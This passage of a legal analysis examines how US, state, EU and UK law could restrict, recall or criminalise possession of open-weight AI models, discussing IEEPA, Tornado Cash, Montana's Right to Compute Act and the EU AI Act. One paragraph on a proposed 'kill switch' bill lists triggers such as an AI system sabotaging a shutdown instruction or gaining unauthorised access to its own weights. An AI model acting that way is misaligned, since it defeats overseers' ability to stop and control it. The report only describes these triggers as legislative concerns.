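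They believe the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even when the help was teaching them to settle disputes peacefully. The decision is good authority that preventing terrorism is a compelling interest and that the government need not prove an attack is imminent. It fits a public release less well. The Court stressed that the law covered only help given under a group's direction or in coordination with it, and a developer that posts a file for anyone to download isn't coordinating with a group.

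Whether the permit requirement survives in court would probably depend on how the law is drafted. A court could strike down a law with no deadline and no appeal for those reasons alone. A law with the four safeguards and a threshold based on danger shown in testing would have a good chance of surviving, even if weights are speech. A threshold based only on training compute would be harder to defend under strict scrutiny because it would also cover harmless large models.

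A challenge to the hosting ban would depend mainly on the reason Congress gives for it. If there is evidence of hidden flaws in models from the named countries, the case would resemble *TikTok*, and a court would probably defer to Congress. If the sponsors spoke mainly about propaganda, the plaintiffs would invoke *Lamont* and ask for strict scrutiny. They could also argue that the ban does not fit its purpose, since it covers a harmless speech-recognition model from a listed country but not a dangerous chatbot from anywhere else. That argument would be weaker under intermediate scrutiny, which tolerates a rough fit.

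A court that thought weights were pure function might still strike down a ban based on propaganda. Salib and his co-authors, who take that view of weights, agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional. The company from the earlier sections, which runs a Chinese model on rented servers, would have to buy its own machines or change models while the case went on. (It might also have a statutory argument, because some federal powers over trade exclude informational materials.)

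Of the three, criminalizing possession is the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. The presumption against prior restraint does not apply, but the law cuts off every use of the model, so Rozenshtein's answer to users, that they can reach models through the cloud, no longer works. The law would apply to a researcher studying the model for flaws and an archive that stores it without running it, as well as to someone planning a crime. That is a lot of restriction to justify even under intermediate scrutiny, under which courts consider whether people have other ways to communicate and whether the law burdens much more speech than necessary.

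The precedents on possession also favour the holder. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, although it could punish people for selling them. The Court allowed an exception for child pornography in 1990, because making it harms real children and people who possess it sustain the market. The law at issue in *TikTok* penalised app stores and hosting companies but not users.

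The government's best reply would be that a listed model is a dangerous object, not a book, so banning possession of it raises no more of a speech question than banning possession of nerve gas. If a court accepted that argument without qualification, the First Amendment would not apply. A court would be more likely to accept it for one model that demonstrably helps people make a pathogen than for a long list compiled by country or size. A legislature that wanted the law to survive would need evidence that each listed model is dangerous, and would need to exempt researchers and archives.

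## Other legal limits on a national-security ban

The president would not need new legislation to restrict a Chinese open-weight model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 already lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and agencies have based several other powers on it. Congress also limited these powers by statute, and courts can enforce those limits without deciding whether model weights are speech.

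### What the executive could order now

To use IEEPA, the president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The list of dealings, quoted in *Marland v. Trump* (E.D. Pa. 2020), includes "holding" and "use", so an order could reach a file that the example company downloaded years ago. IEEPA is poorly suited to restricting Meta's Llama because no foreign country or national has an obvious interest in the model.

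Such a ban might resemble the 2020 order against TikTok, in which the Commerce Department prohibited Americans from, among other things, hosting the app or using its "constituent code" in software available in the United States. If the same terms applied to Kimi K2, the example company would have to remove the model from its product but would not have to delete the file.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses IEEPA to keep a list of people and companies that Americans may not deal with. If OFAC listed Moonshot, the example company could not pay it, use its hosted service or sign the separate agreement that the Kimi K3 licence requires of some hosts. The company would also have to freeze any property it holds in which Moonshot has an interest, and report it within ten business days. This would include weights on the company's own disk only if Moonshot still has an interest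 in them.

In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned the Chinese AI firm Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, three related entities and a venture capital firm that funded Zhisuan over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). As far as is publicly known, none of the five develops a widely used open-weight model.

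Placing a company on the Entity List restricts only exports to that company, though press accounts sometimes confuse a listing with sanctions. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios story, reports that Commerce considered listing several Chinese laboratories in 2025 and that this would effectively block American access to their technology. But Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still lawfully download its models. US government evaluators judged its GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release in June 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If Commerce listed Moonshot, the example company could likewise keep and run its copy.

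Commerce's power to review foreign information technology is better suited to banning a model. It rests on an emergency that President Trump declared under IEEPA in May 2019. The rules cover technology from suppliers under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" such as China, and they mention artificial intelligence by name. Commerce can prohibit people from acquiring, installing or using a product, or from offering it for download. A single order could therefore bind the hub, the cloud provider and the example company, and cover the copy the company already has.

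Commerce has used this power less harshly than the rules allow. In June 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and, starting that September, from sending updates. People who kept using the software faced no penalty. A 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian software in connected cars exempts open-source software, but defines it by its human-readable source code. Model weights have no such code, so a similar rule for AI would need a separate exemption for open-weight models.

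### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988, after officials had seized shipments of books and magazines from countries under embargo. In 1994 it extended the exemption to all materials "regardless of format or medium of transmission", including films, photographs, compact disks and CD-ROMs. The congressional report on the 1994 change said that embargoes should not restrict information that the First Amendment protects.

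Two courts used the exemption to stop the 2020 TikTok ban. On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the part that would have removed the app from American app stores. Law Street Media's *Here We Go Again* reports that he found the ban probably exceeded the president's powers, because IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of information or personal communications. On 30 October, in a case brought by three TikTok creators, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the restrictions on hosting and code. The government argued that it was regulating only transactions between businesses. But according to Midpage's *Marland v. Trump*, Commerce's own memorandum had predicted that the restrictions would make the app much less usable, and Beetlestone held that they at least indirectly regulated informational materials.

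*An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) called her injunction extraordinary. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 and no appeals court ruled on the exemption.

The statute's text gives a company with downloaded weights a good initial argument. It covers "any" information, and its open-ended list of examples includes CD-ROMs, which in 1994 commonly held databases and programs. Paradis's argument that weights represent human writing would also help.

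The government would reply that the TikTok rulings protected users' videos and messages, not the app's code. TikTok continually carried videos across the border, while running a downloaded model on an American server involves no further imports. The statute also doesn't mention software. And if the exemption follows the First Amendment, as the 1994 report suggests, a judge who thinks weights are purely functional has little reason to apply it.

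The government could also cite *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), in which the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied software to Iranian customers. The court accepted OFAC's rule that the exemption covers only works that are already complete, not ones tailored to a client. But it did so by deferring to the agency, and the Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024. Published weights are also complete before anyone downloads them. *Amirnazmi* would be a bigger problem for a company that paid Moonshot to fine-tune a model for it.

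The exemption protects importing and exporting, so it might not cover a ban that forbids only holding or using a model. The company can respond that the exemption stops the president from restricting imports or exports even "indirectly". If the president could forbid Americans to read an imported book, the right to import it would be worthless. The company's reading seems better, though neither TikTok court had to consider property already in the country.

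The exemption also limits Commerce's technology reviews and most OFAC listings, because they are based on IEEPA. It applies to export controls through the provision of the 2018 export statute discussed earlier. It does not limit the orders that removed DeepSeek from federal systems, because those orders are based on procurement law. Congress can also pass a ban that the exemption does not limit, as it did with the 2024 TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld in *TikTok v. Garland*.

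### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

The closest case on sanctions against published software concerns Tornado Cash, a program that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. A user pays a fixed amount into a pool, receives a password and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a different account. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals. Small programs on the Ethereum blockchain, called smart contracts, carry out each step automatically. The developers could change these programs at first, but in 2020 they irreversibly gave up that power over at least twenty of them, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants.

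OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Three months later, OFAC replaced the listing with a broader one that named 53 blockchain addresses. Six users sued, including a man who had used the software to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort. They lost in the trial court but won in the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024.

IEEPA lets the government block "property". In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) held for the court that property must be something that can be owned. Nobody could own the twenty programs, because nobody could change them, remove them or exclude anyone from using them. OFAC's regulations also list contracts and services as property, but the court found that the programs were neither. They were not contracts because no second party had agreed to anything, and they were not services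 because they were only tools that people used to provide a service. Willett noted that Congress could update the statute to cover such software.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and argued that this ended the case. The trial judge disagreed. In April he held the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

Published weights resemble these programs in that Moonshot cannot alter or delete the copies other people hold. But Moonshot claims rights over them. The opinion treats patents and copyrights as property that OFAC can block, and a licence with conditions is an attempt to exclude people who don't meet them. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright does not cover weights, the resemblance is much closer.

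Each copy of a model also has an owner who can delete it or refuse to share it, whereas the smart contracts run on a network that no one can switch off. A court might therefore find that a file of weights is property. Even so, IEEPA might still not cover the example company's copy, because the statute requires a foreign interest in the property and the copy's owner is American. If Moonshot has no copyright and no contract with the company, it is hard to see what interest it has in that copy.

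*Van Loon* gives the developer less protection. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning may not apply where someone keeps some control. Moonshot controls its hosted service, its page on a model hub and its next release. The government can also sanction people and companies directly. OFAC listed Roman Semenov, one of Tornado Cash's developers, by name in August 2023 and did not remove him when it delisted the software. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charge of conspiring to violate sanctions.

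The decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. OFAC's position offers some reassurance to archives elsewhere. Even while the sanctions were in force, OFAC said people could interact with the open-source code as long as they did not use its pooling and transaction functions. By analogy, storing a model would carry less legal risk than running it.

### Whether the statute gives enough authority

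The Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026, holding six to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority looked at the statute's other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", which describe ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans who trade with them. None of these actions raises revenue.

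The ruling is of limited use to a company that wants to keep a Chinese model. The president cannot use IEEPA to impose even a one per cent tariff on a foreign product, but may be able to ban the product, because a ban is closer to what the Court thought the statute allows.

Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, rejected the government's argument that emergencies and foreign affairs are exempt from the doctrine, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so no majority has applied the doctrine to IEEPA.

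The doctrine would help most against an order that stretched the statute to cover open-weight models in general. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency will need new legislation under the doctrine to run a permit system for AI releases, though they say emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. An order against one Chinese developer would be much less vulnerable to this challenge, because IEEPA was written for that kind of measure. An order covering every American model derived partly from a Chinese model would fall somewhere between the two.

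How closely a court can review an order depends on the order's statutory basis. In *Marland* the government argued that judges could not review Commerce's list of banned transactions. Beetlestone rejected this and applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's powers. Courts could not review the president's order under that act, but the order had no effect until Commerce carried it out.

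That act does not cover export decisions, but a company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce plainly exceeded its authority. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument about authority in 2022, when the Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel used it to challenge its place on the Entity List. The Supreme Court compared such arguments to a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

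### Vague rules, past downloads and compensation

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. Rules about a model's origin could easily be too unclear. In an Atlantic Council article, JP Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, to a version that an American startup had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A model trained on a few thousand answers from DeepSeek raises the same problem.

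Courts are stricter about vagueness in criminal laws than in business regulation, where a company can ask the agency what a rule means. A company cannot challenge a rule for being unclear in other cases if the rule plainly covers its own conduct. The example company, which runs the developer's model, would probably lose a vagueness challenge. A company whose model mixes weights from several sources would have a better chance.

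The Constitution bars Congress and the states from punishing an act that was lawful when the person did it. Congress therefore can't criminalize having downloaded Kimi K2 in 2025, but it can criminalize still having the file after a future date, because possession continues after the download. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925). Sig Samuels had lawfully bought alcohol for his home in Georgia before the state banned possessing it. The Court held that the state could seize the bottles because the law punished only his possession of them after it took effect.

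A company subject to a ban should record when it stopped using the model and when it deleted each copy, including backups, because the government has ten years to bring an IEEPA case. Congress doubled that period in 2024. The rule against retroactive punishment does not prevent civil measures. Commerce's technology rules apply to transactions completed as far back as January 2021, so the department could order a company to remove a model it had installed lawfully.

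The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Seizing the company's servers for public use would normally be a taking. A ban on using a file is different, because courts rarely order compensation when a law restricts what people may do with movable property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court denied compensation to dealers who could no longer sell antiques made with eagle feathers, partly because the dealers could still keep and display the antiques.

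Bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun, are a harsher example. A federal rule made owners destroy or surrender them by March 2019. The Federal Circuit refused compensation in 2021, reasoning that the owners had always held them subject to an existing ban on machine guns. AI models are not subject to such a ban, so the company could argue that its case is different. But it paid nothing for the weights, and a court would ask what it had lost beyond the cost of switching. A claim for its own fine-tuned version, on which it spent money, would be stronger. Either claim could win the company only money, usually years later, and not permission to keep using the model.

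### Getting an injunction

A company that needs the model while its case continues has to ask for a preliminary injunction. It must show that it is likely to win, that without one it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, that this harm outweighs the harm to the government, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Judges usually consider the last two requirements together when the government is the defendant.

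The best argument for likelihood of success against an IEEPA order is the exemption for informational materials. Irreparable harm, the second requirement, could be harder to show. According to Goldman's *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*, the creators in *Marland* met it because they would lose access to millions of followers and the sponsorships that came with them. A company that could move to another model within a month could show only ordinary costs, although some courts treat costs as irreparable if the company cannot legally recover them from the government. A researcher whose work concerns that particular model, or a hospital with no approved substitute, would make a better plaintiff.

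The government will argue that the court should defer to its national-security judgment. That argument failed in a TikTok case, where the statute plainly limited the president's power, but it would be more likely to succeed if the only dispute were how dangerous a model is.

An injunction may protect only the plaintiffs who sought it. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts probably cannot grant broader injunctions, although it left open whether they may set aside an entire agency rule under the Administrative Procedure Act. Users would gain most if a hub sued alongside them, because an injunction that covered the hub would let it keep serving the model files.

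| Case | What the government restricted | Time from filing to a ruling against the government | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TikTok v. Trump* | Downloads, updates and hosting of TikTok | 9 days for downloads and updates, 80 days for the rest | The app stayed available |
| *Marland v. Trump* | Hosting TikTok and using its code | 42 days | Stopped the ban 13 days before it began |
| *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* | American investment in a Chinese phone maker | 42 days | The government dropped the listing two months later |
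| *V.O.S. Selections v. Trump*, decided with *Learning Resources* | Imports, through tariffs | About 6 weeks in the trial court, 10 months in the Supreme Court | The tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled |
| *Van Loon* | Use of Tornado Cash | 26 months | The Treasury ended the sanctions four months later |
| *Garland v. Cargill* | Possession of bump stocks | Almost 4 years in the appeals court, 5 years in the Supreme Court | Most owners had already destroyed or surrendered theirs, or kept them illegally |

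The fast rulings came in cases where the plaintiffs sought a preliminary injunction. The tariff cases also moved quickly at first, but the courts suspended their own rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying the tariffs. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun dealer, surrendered his bump stocks and then waited five years for the Supreme Court to hold that the government had no authority to ban them.

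A company that wins an injunction still takes some risk by relying on it. If a higher court later reverses the order, the government might try to punish the company for using the model while the order was in effect, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether the government can do so.

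## Statutes that shield open models and statutes that allow their removal

A company that fights a ban under the First Amendment has to persuade a judge that weights are speech, or that it needs them to speak. In Montana it may be able to skip that argument, because a state statute directly protects the ownership and use of computers and software. The statute restricts only the state and its local governments. Congress has passed nothing similar, and several pending AI bills would create new ways to restrict a model. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties but lets the European Commission demand their withdrawal.

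### Montana's Right to Compute Act

In April 2025, Montana became the first state to pass a right-to-compute law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is roughly strict scrutiny. The definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it should cover both a file of weights and the server that runs it.

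The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include stopping fraud, abating nuisances from data centres, and protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. If a Montana city banned possession of an image generator to prevent such deepfakes, the owner could argue that the state can instead punish people who distribute the deepfakes.

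One clause in the act's operative sentence could defeat much of this. The sentence, section 2-10-204 in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), describes the restrictions it covers with the words "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A city could read these words as an extra condition, requiring the owner to prove first that a constitutional right was violated. The act would then add little to the constitution. The owner would point to the legislature's findings in the same act, which apply the test to any restriction on owning or using computational resources. The owner's reading seems better, since a statute that merely repeated the constitution would be pointless, but the grammar also permits the city's.

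A city might also argue that once it has banned a model, nobody can use it for a "lawful purpose". A court would probably reject that reading because it would let a city justify any ban by the ban itself.

Hubs have a weaker claim than users because the act protects owning and using resources but does not mention publishing them. A hub in Montana could argue that serving files is a use of its own servers. The act does not change intellectual property law, so copyright owners can still send takedown notices and seek destruction orders. Private cloud providers can also still refuse to run a model under the act.

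The act cannot stop a federal ban. Its definition of a government entity covers only state and local bodies, and another section disclaims any effect on federal law. Montana could not have changed this, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could prohibit Californians from growing cannabis at home for medical use even though California allowed it. If Commerce prohibited the use of Kimi K2, a Montana company would have to comply.

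The act also does not bind future Montana legislatures, which can repeal it or pass a ban that conflicts with it. In 2023 Montana banned TikTok statewide, and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. If the legislature banned a Chinese model, a court would normally apply the later, more specific statute over the 2025 act. A company challenging the ban would have to rely on the state or federal constitution. The legislature did find that the Montana constitution's rights to property and expression include a right to compute, but courts decide for themselves what a constitution means. The act is therefore most useful against a city council, a county or a state agency.

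### A lawsuit over a small data centre

No court appears to have ruled on the act yet. In November 2026, CubCloud AI, a company with 18 employees, sued the city of Missoula in a case that might produce a ruling. Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026) reports that CubCloud runs an 850-square-foot data centre and wants to put up a separate building for more machines. In October the city had widened its definition of a data centre and tightened its zoning. According to KPAX's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*, CubCloud complies with the new rules at its present size but argues that they unlawfully prevent it from growing.

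CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, agrees that the city should strictly regulate very large data centres, but he told MTPR that treating his company as one of them was like grouping a local grocery with Walmart (*Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026). The city attorney, Ryan Sudbury, replied that the act does not let data centre companies "locate wherever they please". Missoula County's lawyers have taken the act more seriously. *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations* (Kidston) quotes a county official who said the lawyers had advised that the act probably makes an outright local ban untenable, though the county may still be able to regulate noise, water use and location.

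The dispute is about buildings, but the judge may have to decide whether a challenger must first prove a constitutional violation, and how much evidence "demonstrably necessary" requires. Both answers would also apply to a restriction on a model, although the city's arguments about location would not, because a model file makes no noise and uses no water. Even a favourable ruling could be short-lived, because the legislature meets again in January 2027 and Kidston reports that its members had already requested about 50 draft bills on data centres.

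### Attempts in other states

New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Its House passed a right-to-compute bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it to "interim study" on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June, which is the last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The bill will lapse with the present legislature unless both chambers pass it by the end of December. Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket* reports that an Idaho measure failed in committee. South Carolina also had a bill in committee early in 2026.

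Legislators who want to copy Montana should work from the enacted text. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), an article in favour of such laws, describes the Montana act as requiring a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review. The enacted version contains neither and requires only a risk management policy, and only where an AI system controls critical infrastructure. The difference is large for open-weight models because a developer cannot build a shutdown mechanism into a file that other people run.

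Some New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding the right to the state constitution. Unlike an ordinary statute, an amendment would bind later legislatures as well as cities, but it still could not override federal law.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the strictest bill on Chinese models in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became popular. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321) would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Violators would face the same penalties as under the export control statute.

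An American who knowingly downloaded Kimi K2 from a server in China after that date would risk prosecution. The bill would prohibit importing but does not mention possession or use. The example company could keep the copy it already has, and it could argue that downloading another from an American mirror is not importing if the mirror obtained the file before the deadline. It could not legally obtain new releases from China. The bill has no exception for researchers or open models.

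In September 2025, Hawley introduced a second bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, covering the most powerful models from any country. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) notes that "deploy" would include releasing an open-source system, and that violations would carry fines of at least a million dollars a day. The bill would restrict release but would not assign anyone to retrieve copies.

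Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the "kill switch" bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious loss of control. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that could trigger an order, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or 100 million dollars in damage would also qualify. Companies would have to maintain the means to block users, reduce computing power, disable particular capabilities and stop the system entirely.

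The bill covers systems that a company runs for others through a hosted service or programming interface. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the system must have cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The bill would not cover a developer that only posts weights for download, nor would it cover the example company unless its product met the $500 million threshold.

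A large cloud provider that serves an open-weight model might meet them. If it received a shutdown order, its customers would lose that service, but the order would not bind a company running the same weights on its own machines. The bill would also require anyone who receives an order to preserve the model's weights, so the provider would keep its copy.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give Homeland Security some discretion over which companies to cover, and one factor it lists is how a developer makes its weights available. An official could treat open release as a reason for leniency, because no single company controls the model, or as a reason for concern, because nobody can switch it off. If the duty to maintain a shutdown ability ever extended to copies that other people hold, a developer could comply only by keeping its weights private.

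The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. More American releases would give the example company better substitutes. But such promotion creates no right to keep a particular model, and the publicity might push customers away from the model the company uses now.

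None of these bills will carry over into the Congress that opens on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not become law by then. The kill switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended. It has a good chance of returning, because Democrats will control the new House and have elected Lieu chair of their caucus. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has also called for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Hawley can reintroduce his bill on Chinese AI, but he will be in a minority of 44 senators. Blumenthal, his co-sponsor on a separate bill, will be in the majority.

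### What the EU exempts, and under which licences

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Each set of rules has its own exemption for open releases.

The EU AI Act does not apply to an AI system under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, involves a practice the act prohibits, or triggers a transparency duty such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The developer of a free and open-source model does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

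These exemptions reduce developers' paperwork. They do not give anyone a right to publish a model or keep using it, so a user could not invoke them to stop a model from being withdrawn. The example company would gain little from them directly if it sold its product in Europe, because the product is neither free nor open.

To qualify, a model must come with public weights and public information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, change and redistribute it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the developer may not charge for the model, limit it to research or non-commercial use, require a separate licence for particular uses, or restrict users once they pass a certain size. The developer may require attribution and require people to redistribute the model under the same or comparable terms. It may also impose proportionate safety restrictions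 on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences pass easily. The Llama 4 and Kimi K3 licences fail because they require some companies to obtain a separate licence. Moonshot's earlier licence for Kimi K2 is harder to classify, because it requires only attribution, which the guidelines allow, but requires it only of large users. The Gemma and OpenRAIL licences pass only if each of their use restrictions is a proportionate safety measure. The guidelines bind only the Commission, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the act differently.

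The most capable models lose the exemption however open their licence is. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, and the result by six. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2:

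6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

Kimi K2 is therefore below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 by Meta's count, is well above it. The developer of a model above the threshold has to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft, even if anyone can download them.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose one. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This makes the exemption easier to narrow than the rest of the act is to amend, since amendments need the approval of both Parliament and the member states.

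Someone who modifies an open model can also become its legal provider. Under the guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used for the original training. For Kimi K2 the threshold would be about 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes, so the example company could adapt the model to its product without taking on Moonshot's duties.

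### What a European recall could reach

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may request that a provider restrict the availability of a model, or withdraw or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The article does not expressly limit recall to models with systemic risk, and it has no exception for open-source models. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any resulting commitments binding.

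The act defines recall only for AI systems, as a measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. This suits a hosted model, which the provider can switch off, but fits a downloaded file badly, because the holder can return the file and still keep a copy, and the developer cannot disable a copy on someone else's machine. Moonshot could at most remove its own page, ask hubs to remove theirs, warn users and stop supporting the model.

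Article 93 applies to providers. The operator of a Frankfurt mirror that stores Kimi K2 under its original name is probably not a provider, because it did not develop the model and does not market it as its own. The example company is not one either. A Chinese developer without European assets could ignore the fine, although it might not want to lose European customers for its hosted service. No recall of an open-weight model appears to have tested these limits.

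National authorities can reach users more directly. If a finished AI system presents a risk, they can order its "operator" to correct, withdraw or recall it. The act counts companies that use a system at work as operators. An authority in Spain could therefore order the example company to take its product off the Spanish market if the model made it dangerous. For serious risks that they cannot eliminate in another way, the authorities can require websites to remove content about a product and, if a site refuses, require internet companies to restrict access to the site. A hub might receive such an order, but the order would have to concern a product, not just a model that someone finds objectionable.

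Even these powers apply to supply and use. The AI Act does not make it an offence to possess model weights. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption does not cover Kimi K2, even when a university studies it, because Moonshot built the model for general use, but the university's own research models can qualify.

### Expression and research rights in Europe

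A provider that receives a demand from the Commission can challenge it in the EU's General Court. It could invoke Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", and Article 13, under which scientific research is free of constraint. The Charter allows limits on both rights if the limits are set out in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate to a legitimate aim. A recall would be easier to defend if it exempted researchers, or if the Commission could show that milder measures would not have worked.

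Challengers could draw on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty with a similar right to expression. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to use a dish aerial to show Soviet satellite television at a trade fair, and the Swiss authorities refused because the Soviet Union had not consented. The court found a violation because freedom of expression covers the means of receiving information as well as the content, and restricting the means interferes with receiving the information. A European court could similarly treat a model as a means by which people obtain information, much as some American scholars propose, without having to decide that weights are speech.

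Users have difficulty challenging decisions in the EU's courts, because they generally have to show that a decision addressed to someone else concerns them directly and individually. The European Court of Human Rights has been more generous. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), it let three law academics challenge a ban on YouTube, although the ban was not addressed to them, because they used the site in their academic work and had no equivalent source. They won because Turkish law did not authorise blocking the whole site. A researcher who needs a particular model could make a similar argument, but would have to go through the national courts first.

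European judges are probably more willing than American ones to accept a ban meant to stop propaganda. In March 2022 the EU prohibited companies from carrying the Russian state channels RT and Sputnik, and that July the General Court upheld the measure against RT's French subsidiary. The court gave weight to the war in Ukraine and to the ban being temporary. A measure against a Chinese model in peacetime would be harder to justify.

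### A British offence of possessing a model

Britain offers the clearest example of a state seeking to make possession of a model a crime. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", a term that covers programs and electronic files made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence takes effect only once the bill becomes an act and ministers bring the relevant section into force, so its commencement date matters to hosts with British users.

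Whether the offence applies depends on the file's purpose. A general image model such as Stable Diffusion can be misused to produce illegal images, but nobody made it for that purpose, so the offence should not cover it. The offence would cover a version that someone fine-tuned on abuse images, as well as a small add-on file that changes a general model's weights so that it produces such images.

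In November 2025 the government proposed an addition that would let authorised developers and child-protection bodies test ordinary models for this ability. Without permission, a tester could commit an offence just by producing an image. The proposal assumes that general models will stay lawful and that their developers should make them safer.

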